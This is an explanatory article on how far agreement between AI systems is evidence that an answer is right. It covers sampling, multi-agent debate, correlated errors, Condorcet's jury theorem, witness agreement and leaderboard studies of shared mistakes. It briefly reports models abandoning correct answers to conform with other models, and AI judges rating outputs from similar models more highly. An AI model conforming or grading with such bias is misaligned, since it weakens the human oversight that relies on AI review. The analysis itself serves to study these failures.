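# Agreement between two AI systems as evidence that an answer is correct

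## What does it mean for two AI systems to converge on an answer?

A common way to check an AI system's answer is to ask another AI system. Suppose a user asks two chatbots from different companies how many days an opened vial of a certain medicine keeps in the refrigerator. The user then copies each chatbot's reply into the other's window, asks for criticism, and passes the criticisms back and forth. After three rounds, both chatbots give 28 days as the answer.

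How much the user has learned from this agreement depends on how the models arrived at 28, so it shouldn't automatically count as the testimony of two witnesses. The two final replies don't show how the models got there. Both may have answered 28 before either had read the other's reply. Or one may have started at 14 and changed its answer, either because the other's criticism showed that it had misread the label or merely because the other model repeated 28.

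### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text. At each point the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more likely. Further training, on questions with rated or checkable answers, turns this predictor into a system that responds to requests. The finished model has learned which continuations are likely, and a mistake that many pages repeat can be among the most likely.

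To answer a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and the likelier token's probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Since models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, one different token early on can lead to a different conclusion, so the same prompt can produce an answer of 28 days on one run and 14 days on another.

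Some variation remains even at temperature 0, which should remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers, so the answer one person gets can depend on how busy the server is.

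### Three things that go by the name of agreement

A single model can agree with itself when it is asked the same question many times in separate conversations. Its self-consistency on that question is the share of samples that give the most common answer, though researchers also use "self-consistency" for the method of returning that answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) writes this share as C = n_maj / K, where K is the number of samples and n_maj is the number that give the most common answer. If 40 of 50 samples give the answer "28 days", C is 0.8. C measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one answer. At temperature 0, C is 1 or close to it whether the answer is right or wrong, because the software no longer draws at random.

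Two AI systems agree independently when they give the same answer before either has seen the other's work. "Independent" here describes the procedure and does not imply that their answers are statistically independent. For example, two models that have never exchanged a message may both have learned a medicine's storage time from the same outdated leaflet.

The user with the vial has agreement after exchange, which means that two systems give the same answer after reading each other's answers or criticisms. A round is one cycle in which both systems read the other's last reply and answer again. The exchange is usually just pasted text. A prompt in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) gives the model the question, its own previous answer and the answers of four other agents, asks it to reconsider, and has it rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) pastes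 in the other model's whole discussion. Its instructions tell the model to keep its position if the argument is unconvincing, and also that "it is natural and good to revise based on strong arguments". This wording is part of the procedure, so a user who types "the other model disagrees, are you sure?" is following a rather different procedure.

In multi-agent debate, AI systems read each other's answers and then answer again. The agents usually need not take opposite sides, and they are often copies of a single model. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, use three copies. Each copy answers alone in round 0. In every later round, it receives the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' responses, and then gives a final answer. The main runs last three rounds, and a longer series lasts twelve. In a control, the copies go through the same number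 of rounds without seeing each other's responses. A model may change its answer simply because it gets a second chance, so a change counts as conformity only if it would not have happened had the model reconsidered alone.

A debate of this form yields more than one kind of agreement. Matching answers in round 0 are independent agreement, while matching answers in round 3 are agreement after the systems have exchanged replies. If the systems are copies of one model, agreement in round 0 is also self-consistency on a small scale. Researchers can tell the two kinds apart only if they save the opening replies.

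### Benchmarks, answer keys and votes

To test whether systems that agree tend to be right, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models to compare their scores. They mark the replies against an answer key, a list of reference answers that papers often call labels or ground truth. Ding uses two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, which has competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Two systems that guessed uniformly at random would match a quarter of the time on GPQA Diamond and once in a thousand times on AIME, so luck can account for a match much more easily on the four-option questions.

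Ding can use an answer key to calculate two quantities besides self-consistency (C). A is the share of samples that are correct, and M is 1 if the most common answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. In the earlier vial example, the answer was 28 days in 40 of the fifty samples and 14 days in the other 10. If the correct answer is 14 days, then C is 0.8, A is 0.2 and M is 0. The model is highly self-consistent but wrong, and C alone would not reveal the error.

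*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) points out that convergence in a group of systems also depends only on the final answers, so an observer can detect it without an answer key. The observer needs the key to tell whether the consensus is correct.

Outside a benchmark, users usually have no answer key, and for some questions nobody does. Batra and colleagues assembled 2,400 questions, 700 of which have no reference answer. For those 700, they treat a change of answer as a sign of influence and do not assess correctness. Other studies build a substitute for the key. *EviDial* (2026), a study of AI predictions of depression from dialogue transcripts, uses the consensus of a panel of models as its reference standard and adds a separate blind check by human annotators on 120 items. The human check is useful because any mistake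 the whole panel makes becomes part of the reference standard.

Majority voting gives each sample or system one vote and returns the answer with the most votes, even if that is less than half. When the samples all come from one model, this method is called self-consistency. Two systems either agree or tie, so voting can't settle a disagreement between them. This is one reason to add a round of criticism, which could break the tie.

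### Where people rely on agreement today

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

Anthropic reports that its Claude models write about 90% of the code for Claude Code, its coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) explains that several agents search each proposed change for bugs in parallel, and others then vote on every bug they report. The process also includes automated tests, a security review and, for riskier changes, human approval. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) objects that all the AI reviewers are Claude, and that votes from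 one model are not independent. Such a vote is closer to self-consistency than to independent agreement, although agents with different instructions and a fresh view of the code do more than repeat one prompt.

GitHub's Copilot tool can pass a plan or a piece of code to a critic that runs on a different model from the one doing the work. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that a different model will probably have different blind spots and biases. GitHub extended the feature in May 2026, so Claude can now review the work of OpenAI's GPT models as well as the other way round (GitHub, 2026). The critic reads the first model's work before judging it, so its approval is not independent agreement, although the documentation describes the two models as offering independent perspectives.

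The Researcher agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant can combine two models in either of two ways. In Model Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question, and users can inspect both reports along with a summary of where they agree and diverge. Microsoft says that users can then choose between them "with higher confidence". In Critique, Microsoft says, GPT writes the report and Claude works on the draft before the user receives it. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) noted at the launch in March that Critique would be the default under automatic model selection.

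Some procedures use approval as the signal to stop. *Codex Plan Review (Iterative)*, a set of instructions for a Claude Code plugin, has Claude send its plan to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then revise it based on the feedback and resubmit it until Codex approves, for at most five rounds. A loop that ends before the limit always ends in agreement, so the final "approved" is weaker evidence than the same verdict from a reviewer who looked once and could have rejected the plan for good. Teaching slides in UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* list "review should continue until the reviewer approves" as a common misunderstanding. They recommend capping the number of rounds and having a human decide whatever remains in dispute, and they warn that "the cap does not certify". Anthropic's team had the opposite problem, a loop that didn't settle. One change went through more than fifty review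 rounds overnight, and according to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink.

Developers also use agreement to score AI systems. They increasingly have models grade other models' output, often with a panel of models as judges. If the judges agree, developers accept the verdict. Ding describes the intuition behind these panels as "agreement signals correctness".

### Two ways agreement can mislead

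The models' agreement could mislead the user with the vial if both started with the same error or if one changed its answer to match the other's. The table shows five ways both models could end up answering 28 days.

| Model A at first | Model B at first | Correct answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 28 | Both were right from the start |
| 28 | 28 | 14 | Both began with the same error |
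| 28 | 14 | 28 | The exchange corrected model B |
| 28 | 14 | 14 | Model B gave up the right answer |
| 28 | 7 | 14 | Both were wrong, and model B adopted A's error |

The second row shows a shared error, where both models give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake. Criticism may still expose it, but there is no disagreement to prompt anyone to look for it. Using a model from another company helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

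The last two rows end in false consensus, which is agreement on a wrong answer that the models reached through exchange. In the final row, the two first answers form a joint error, meaning that both systems are wrong, whether or not their answers match. Because these answers differed, the user could tell that at least one model was mistaken. After three rounds, the models agreed on an answer that was still wrong, and the user no longer had that warning.

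Saved first replies narrow the possibilities to the top two rows if both systems said 28, or to the bottom three if they differed. The replies alone don't show which of the remaining rows is correct, because a good argument and a bad one can both change a system's answer, and a shared belief can produce matching answers whether it is true or false. How much the agreement should raise the user's confidence depends on how often each of these histories occurs.

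## How much should agreement raise confidence in an answer?

Suppose the user with the vial asks two AI systems a yes/no question: does the medicine keep for 28 days after opening? Neither system sees the other's reply, and both answer yes. They could agree because both are well informed or because both learned the same mistake. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that it is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability given new evidence, converts that difference into a level of confidence.

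### Two systems and a yes/no question

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The revised odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

Suppose systems A and B are each right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the user starts out considering yes and no equally likely, at odds of 1 to 1. A is four times as likely to answer yes when yes is correct (80%) as when it isn't (20%), so a yes from A raises the odds that yes is correct to 4 to 1. If B's errors are independent of A's, a yes from B multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%.

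Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 questions, both systems are right on 64 (80% of 80) and both are wrong on 4 (20% of 20), so they agree on 68 and are right on 64 of those. On the other 32 they disagree, and each is right half the time. A user who accepts every agreed answer and tosses a coin over the rest can expect to get 64 + 16 = 80 right, the same as A alone. Adding B doesn't increase the number of right answers, but it shows the user which 68 answers deserve more trust than before and which 32 deserve less.

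The 94% is also an average over both possible answers, and agreement on one can be much more reliable than agreement on the other. Suppose the user asks whether each line in a program contains a bug, and 5% of the lines do. The odds of a bug start at 1 to 19. Two independent yeses raise the odds only to 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%, while two independent noes make it 99.7% likely that the line is clean.

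### Errors that go together

Two systems that learned from the same outdated leaflet will tend to fail on the same questions. Error correlation, written ρ, measures that tendency. Score each system 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right; ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of scores. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the systems always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to write the rate of joint error for two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂:

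joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for errors of any kind, not just false claims that two models both accept. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the term with ρ is the overlap that correlation adds or removes.

In the example, both error rates are 0.2, so their product is 0.04 and the square-root term is 0.16. A correlation of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 to the joint error, raising it from 0.04 to 0.104. Each system is still right 80% of the time, so the share of questions that both get right also rises by 0.064, from 0.64 to 0.704. Of the answers they agree on, 0.704 / (0.704 + 0.104), or about 87%, are right.

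| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreed answers that are right | A's errors that B exposes by disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 19.2% | 87% | 48% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

As the correlation rises, the systems agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. At a correlation of 1 they always agree, so the user's confidence should stay at the 80% that A's answer alone would have justified. A correlation of 0.4 is plausible, since Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations from about 0.25 to 0.42, depending on how they read the models' judgments and whether the models came from one family.

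The accuracy of two systems does not determine how often they are both wrong on the same question. The rate of joint error can be as high as the lower of their two error rates, and it can be as low as zero if those rates sum to less than 100%. With error rates of 10% and 5%, for example, both systems would be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors were independent, but the true figure could be as high as 5%. The two systems in the worked example might never fail on the same question, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.25, and any answer they agreed on would then be right. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett describes two people, each strong wherever the other is weak, whose agreement is stronger evidence than that of two independent people. He grants that this is probably rarer than the ordinary kind of dependence.

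A low correlation between the two systems' errors also helps little if one system makes too many of them. If B's errors were independent of A's but B were right only 60% of the time, an agreed answer would be right about 86% of the time. That is slightly worse than the result with the more accurate B, whose errors had a correlation of 0.4 with A's.

### More than two possible answers

On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match. If the user instead asks how many days the vial keeps, one system may wrongly answer 7 and the other 28, and the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. The probability of a shared error, in which both systems give the same wrong answer, is therefore the probability that both are wrong multiplied by the share of those cases in which their answers match.

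If two systems are each right on 80% of questions, make errors independently, and give the same wrong answer 10% of the time when both are wrong, then both are right on 64% of questions and share an error on only 0.4%. More than 99% of the answers they agree on are then right. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4 and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, both are wrong on 10.4% of questions and share an error on about 6.2%. An agreed answer is then right about 92% of the time.

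The rate at which wrong answers match can matter more than the correlation between failures. Two systems that always failed on the same questions, but whose wrong answers matched only 10% of the time, would still be right on nearly 98% of the answers they agreed on. So measuring how often two models fail together isn't enough to determine how much their agreement should raise confidence in an answer to an open-ended question. A large number of possible answers doesn't guarantee a low matching rate either. An AIME problem has 999 possible wrong answers, but if a common algebra mistake leads to 144, many of the wrong answers will be 144.

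### When agreement counts against an answer

So far, each system has been right more often than wrong. On some classes of question, systems are wrong more often than right, perhaps because a popular misconception is more common in the training text than the correction. Suppose two independent systems are each right on 30% of the yes/no questions in such a class. Both are right on 9% and both are wrong on 49%, so they agree on 58% of the questions, and the agreed answer is right on about 16% of those. The second system's agreement therefore lowers the probability that the first system's answer is correct from 30% to about 16%. If a question is known to belong to this class, the opposite of the agreed answer is more likely to be correct.

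Users rarely know whether a question is misleading, because misleading questions look like any others. Even when systems are 80% accurate on a class of questions, many of those questions can be misleading. For example, suppose a class has 1,000 straightforward questions and 200 misleading ones. If each of two systems answers 90% of the straightforward questions and 30% of the misleading ones correctly, each is 80% accurate overall. Suppose also that the two systems' errors are independent within each group.

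| Group | Both right | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 straightforward questions | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 200 misleading questions | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| All 1,200 questions | 828 | 108 | 88% |

Across all 1,200 questions the error correlation is about 0.31, although neither system has influenced the other. It comes entirely from the mixture of misleading questions and others. A mistake by A is a sign that the question is misleading, and therefore that B has probably made the mistake too. In Barnett's classroom version, a teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so the students tend to get the same problems wrong without copying.

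### Condorcet's jury theorem and dependent voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave the classic argument in 1785 that larger groups can be more reliable. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each is right with the same probability above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Then the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as the number grows, and the probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority of three voters is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. In a very large group, almost exactly 80% of the votes will be correct, so the majority is almost certain to be right.

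Secret ballots do not guarantee the independence that the theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be statistically dependent even when no voter influences another. Voters may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same noisy room, and such common causes usually make their errors positively correlated.

An obvious repair is to assume that errors are independent only once their common causes are held fixed. This works for the 1,200 questions, where errors are independent within each group. But the theorem would then also need voters to be competent within each group, meaning right more than half the time, and they are right only 30% of the time on the misleading questions. Across all the questions together, voters are competent, but their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy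 entry calls this a fundamental tension between the independence and competence assumptions, which are almost never justified together.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) accept the tension and prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". The theorem assumes that, across cases, voters' accuracy is above 50% by any given amount at least as often as it is below 50% by that amount. Majority votes then become more accurate as the group grows, but only up to a ceiling, because adding voters doesn't correct misleading evidence that they all share. The ceiling is the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which the two are equally likely.

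A huge panel would answer 83% of the 1,200 questions correctly, compared with 80% for one system, because its majority would be right on every straightforward question and wrong on every misleading one. A panel of five does better, at about 85%, because it sometimes gets a misleading question right by luck. Adding more systems eventually lowers accuracy here because the example breaks Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition: there are questions with 30% accuracy but none with 70%.

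Other work models dependence as correlation between votes. Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991) was an early treatment, and his later papers include theorems in which more independence gives better majority decisions. Kaniovski (2008) found that positive correlation lowers a jury's competence and negative correlation raises it. In his model, adding members to a positively correlated jury can make it worse up to a certain size, after which further members help. Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017) showed that a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth in a large population, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small. That would happen if each new voter brought mostly unrelated errors. In the 1,200 questions, the covariance between two systems' errors (the ρ term in the joint-error formula)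 is 0.05 for every pair, however many systems join the panel.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis applied the same reasoning to "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report alone may be weak evidence, but together they can make the story highly probable. There are many false stories a witness could tell, so several witnesses would be very unlikely to pick the same one by chance.

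*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, by the philosopher William Roche, describes a case in which ten suspects are equally likely to be guilty and several witnesses independently name Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit only 20% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the nine innocent suspects. A witness is then 2.25 times as likely to name Smith if Smith is guilty (20%) as if Smith is innocent (8.9%). One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 20%, two raise it to 36%, and five to about 86%.

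These witnesses are wrong four times out of five, yet their agreement is strong evidence because their errors are spread over nine people, so they still name the culprit more often than anyone else. By contrast, two systems that were right 30% of the time on yes/no questions made each other's answers less credible when they agreed. If 40% of the witnesses named one innocent man because he looked like the culprit, they would agree on him more often than on the culprit.

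Lewis added that each report must have some credibility of its own. The details of a novel also fit together, and that is no reason to believe them. Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, disagreed in 1985, arguing that if enough witnesses independently told the same story, truth-telling would be the only available explanation, even if they were known liars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sketches a proof by the philosopher Erik Olsson that Lewis was right on the usual definitions. A report that is equally likely whether the story is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the combined ratio for any number of independent reports like it is also 1. Twenty such witnesses against Smith would leave the probability of his guilt at 10%.

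BonJour's side of the argument can sound convincing because people imagine witnesses who are equally likely to be liars or truth-tellers. As Roche explains, such witnesses already have some credibility. If there are nine false names to choose from, a witness whose report provides no evidence must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Michael Huemer, who had earlier argued against BonJour, later replaced the usual definitions of independence and of lacking credibility with his own, under which independent reports that lack individual credibility can still support each other. He showed that such support is possible, but not that it always occurs when his conditions hold.

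In Olsson's proof, two reports are independent if, once the truth is known, one doesn't help predict the other. A common source breaks this condition. If four of the five witnesses only repeat what the first told them, they would have named Smith whether or not he was guilty. Each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that he is guilty stays at the 20% justified by the first report.

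So far we have assumed that the sources' reliability is known. When it is unknown, agreement can also be evidence about how reliable the sources are, and then diverse sources aren't always best. In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bovens and Hartmann (2004) study how much reports that fit together should raise confidence in what they report. They also showed that two positive tests from one device sometimes confirm a hypothesis better than one positive test from each of two devices, as Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) explain in *The problem of dependency*.

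Two positive results from the same test kit can be stronger evidence than one positive from each of two kits. Suppose a kit has a 20% chance of working perfectly, and a broken kit comes up positive at random 20% of the time. For a hypothesis that starts at 50%, two positives from the same kit raise the probability to about 88%, while positives from two separate kits raise it to about 84%. A broken kit would seldom come up positive twice, so the repetition is evidence that this one works. If each kit has a 60% chance of working, two separate kits raise the probability slightly more. The result depends on broken kits giving random readings. A language model that has learned a false storage time may repeat it on every run, so a stable answer is much weaker evidence that the model is reliable.

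### Does a dependent opinion add anything?

Two doctors who give the same diagnosis may have trained at the same school, read the same test results or talked to each other. Pilditch and colleagues point out that these could all produce the same correlation between the doctors' reports, yet each needs a different model. Doctors who rely on the same faulty blood test will both be wrong however good their judgment is, while doctors who confer might catch each other's mistakes. They also note that dependent sources sometimes provide more information than independent ones. Whether the second doctor's opinion is worth having can therefore depend on why the reports are correlated, which a single figure for the correlation doesn't show.

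In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should weigh the agreement of a guru's followers when they believe whatever he believes. Once the novice knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement is further evidence for it only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when he is wrong. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1 for a blind follower, who is certain to agree in both cases, so any number of such followers adds no evidence.

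A follower who sometimes disagrees with the guru can still add no evidence. Whether he agrees 80% of the time or 40%, his agreement adds nothing if the rate is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett gives the example of a student who rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If the neighbour is right 80% of the time, the answers on which they agree are also right 80% of the time, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.58. So when two systems differ in accuracy, their agreement can add no evidence even if the correlation between their errors is well below 1.

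Goldman's ratio gives the same result for systems A and B. At a correlation of 0.4, B agrees with A on 88% of the questions that A gets right and on 52% of those that A gets wrong. The ratio is about 1.7, compared with 4 when errors are independent. It raises the odds that A is correct from 4 to 1 to about 6.8 to 1, or 87%, as found earlier. Agreement between partly dependent systems therefore still raises confidence, but by less than agreement between independent ones.

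Several philosophers have disputed the principle that dependent opinions add nothing. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that nobody had found a kind of dependence that makes the principle true for epistemic peers, people who are equals in evidence and reasoning. If a student copies an answer only after checking it, or after concluding that his neighbour is good at logic, his agreement adds support. Lackey argues that a student who copies blindly is too irrational to be a peer, so the principle doesn't apply to him.

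Barnett sets out her argument and answers it with a case in which everyone is competent and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the same visible cue, which is right 90% of the time and which they never misapply. They all reach the same verdict on any given bird, and together they justify 90% confidence, the same as any one of them would. On Barnett's account, a second opinion is redundant if one could have predicted it with certainty from the first. The chicken example fits language models better than the guru example does, because two models can have learned the same rule of thumb without ever exchanging a message.

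Lackey's careful copier and Goldman's blind follower don't really conflict. Goldman requires only partial independence, and he allows that a second expert who hears the first one's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none can add support. The double-checking student meets this condition. Suppose, as in one of Barnett's versions, that he reads A's answers, leaves the right ones alone and catches half of the wrong ones. He endorses all 80 of A's right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so an endorsed answer is right about 89% of the time. His endorsement is therefore slightly better evidence than agreement from system B, answering separately, at a correlation of 0.4, even though he read A's work first.

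Suppose a user pastes one model's answer into the other's window. If the second model would have accepted a bad argument as readily as a good one, its approval adds nothing, however many reasons it gives. If it accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 45% of the time, its approval doubles the odds that the answer is right. Repeated exchanges are harder to assess, because a system may mistake its own earlier opinion for new evidence when the other repeats it.

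## How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

The examples so far have assumed how often two systems are both wrong and how often their wrong answers match. Researchers can measure both rates by comparing models' answers on each question in a benchmark. Most large studies use multiple-choice questions, because a program can easily check whether two wrong answers are the same.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looks only at questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 such questions, both models are wrong on 40, and they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40. Both models then fail on 40% of the questions, and their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 24%, the share of the 100 questions on which the models make the same mistake.

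### Matching wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the matching rate on two leaderboards that publish each model's answer to every question. HuggingFace's leaderboard covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Stanford's Helm leaderboard also includes commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

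| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042, with four options each | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that a model that misses a question picks at random among the wrong options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. The most extreme pair on Helm was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, so a user who picked them for their different makers would have gained almost nothing.

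When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both missed. The paper's regression predicts about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company added only 2 percentage points.

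Better models can still share fewer errors in total, because they are wrong less often. If two models both fail on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they share an error on 12% of all questions. If two better models both fail on 8% and give the same wrong answer on 74% of those, they share an error on about 6%. An answer the better models agree on is more likely to be right, but when both are wrong, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the error.

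Kim and colleagues also report how often two models give the same answer to questions that at least one of them got wrong. For an otherwise average pair from different companies, the figure is about 24% on both leaderboards. The Helm result is therefore close to the 100-question example. If the two models are equally accurate, each gets about 70 of every 100 such questions wrong, and the other gives the same wrong answer on 24 of those 70, or roughly a third.

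The Helm figures also allow a rough estimate of how often agreed answers were right. An average pair agreed on 69% of all questions. Together with the other two rates, this implies that each model was right about 71% of the time and that the answers they agreed on were right about 86% of the time. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, agreed answers would have been right about 95% of the time.

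It is unrealistic to assume that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, because some are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a stricter baseline that accounts for how often all the other models' wrong answers match on the same question. A pair scores above zero only if it shares wrong answers more often than this baseline predicts. This better tests whether two particular models are unusually alike. A user deciding whether to trust an agreement should still look at the raw matching rate, because it includes the wrong answers that the pair shares with every other model.

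In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The average correlation between two models' departures from human ratings was about 0.65. Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, but 20 rejections from correlated models are weaker evidence of that than 20 independent rejections would be.

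### Adjusting similarity for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

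A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means perfect agreement. Negative values mean they agree less often than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues calculate the observed agreement from the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, and they average these sums over all questions. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. If one model favours an option by 51 to 49 and the other rejects it by the same margin, comparing only their top answers would treat them as opposites even though they are nearly identical. Using probabilities avoids this.

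The expected agreement has two parts. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and every question has m options, then

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers chance matches among the m − 1 wrong ones. Suppose two models are fully confident in every answer, are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and agree on 75% of them. The agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The observed agreement is 0.097 above that, and perfect agreement would be 0.347 above it, so κ is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28.

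Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. On both benchmarks, average similarity rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

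This result and the one from Kim and colleagues both use models from the same HuggingFace leaderboard, so they are not fully independent, although Helm and BIG-Bench Hard add separate evidence. The data date from early 2025 or before, so they can't show how similar the strongest models of late 2026 are.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a statistical adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This method overrated models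 less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever that model had made the same mistake.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

A correlation is hard to interpret on its own, so some researchers convert it into an effective number of votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli used the majority label as the answer key.

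Kohli then calculated the error correlation for all 36 pairs of judges. The paper calls it φ, but for scores of 0 and 1 it is the same quantity as ρ in the joint-error formula. The average was 0.391. For a panel of k judges, the effective number of votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from comparing the variances of averaged votes. If each vote has variance v, the average of k independent votes has variance v/k. Correlated votes tend to be wrong together, so their errors cancel less often and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026). The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

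For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Two judges with the same correlation count as 2 / 1.391, or about 1.44 votes, so the second judge adds less than half a vote. Five judges count as 1.95 votes. At this correlation, the total can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56 votes, however many judges there are.

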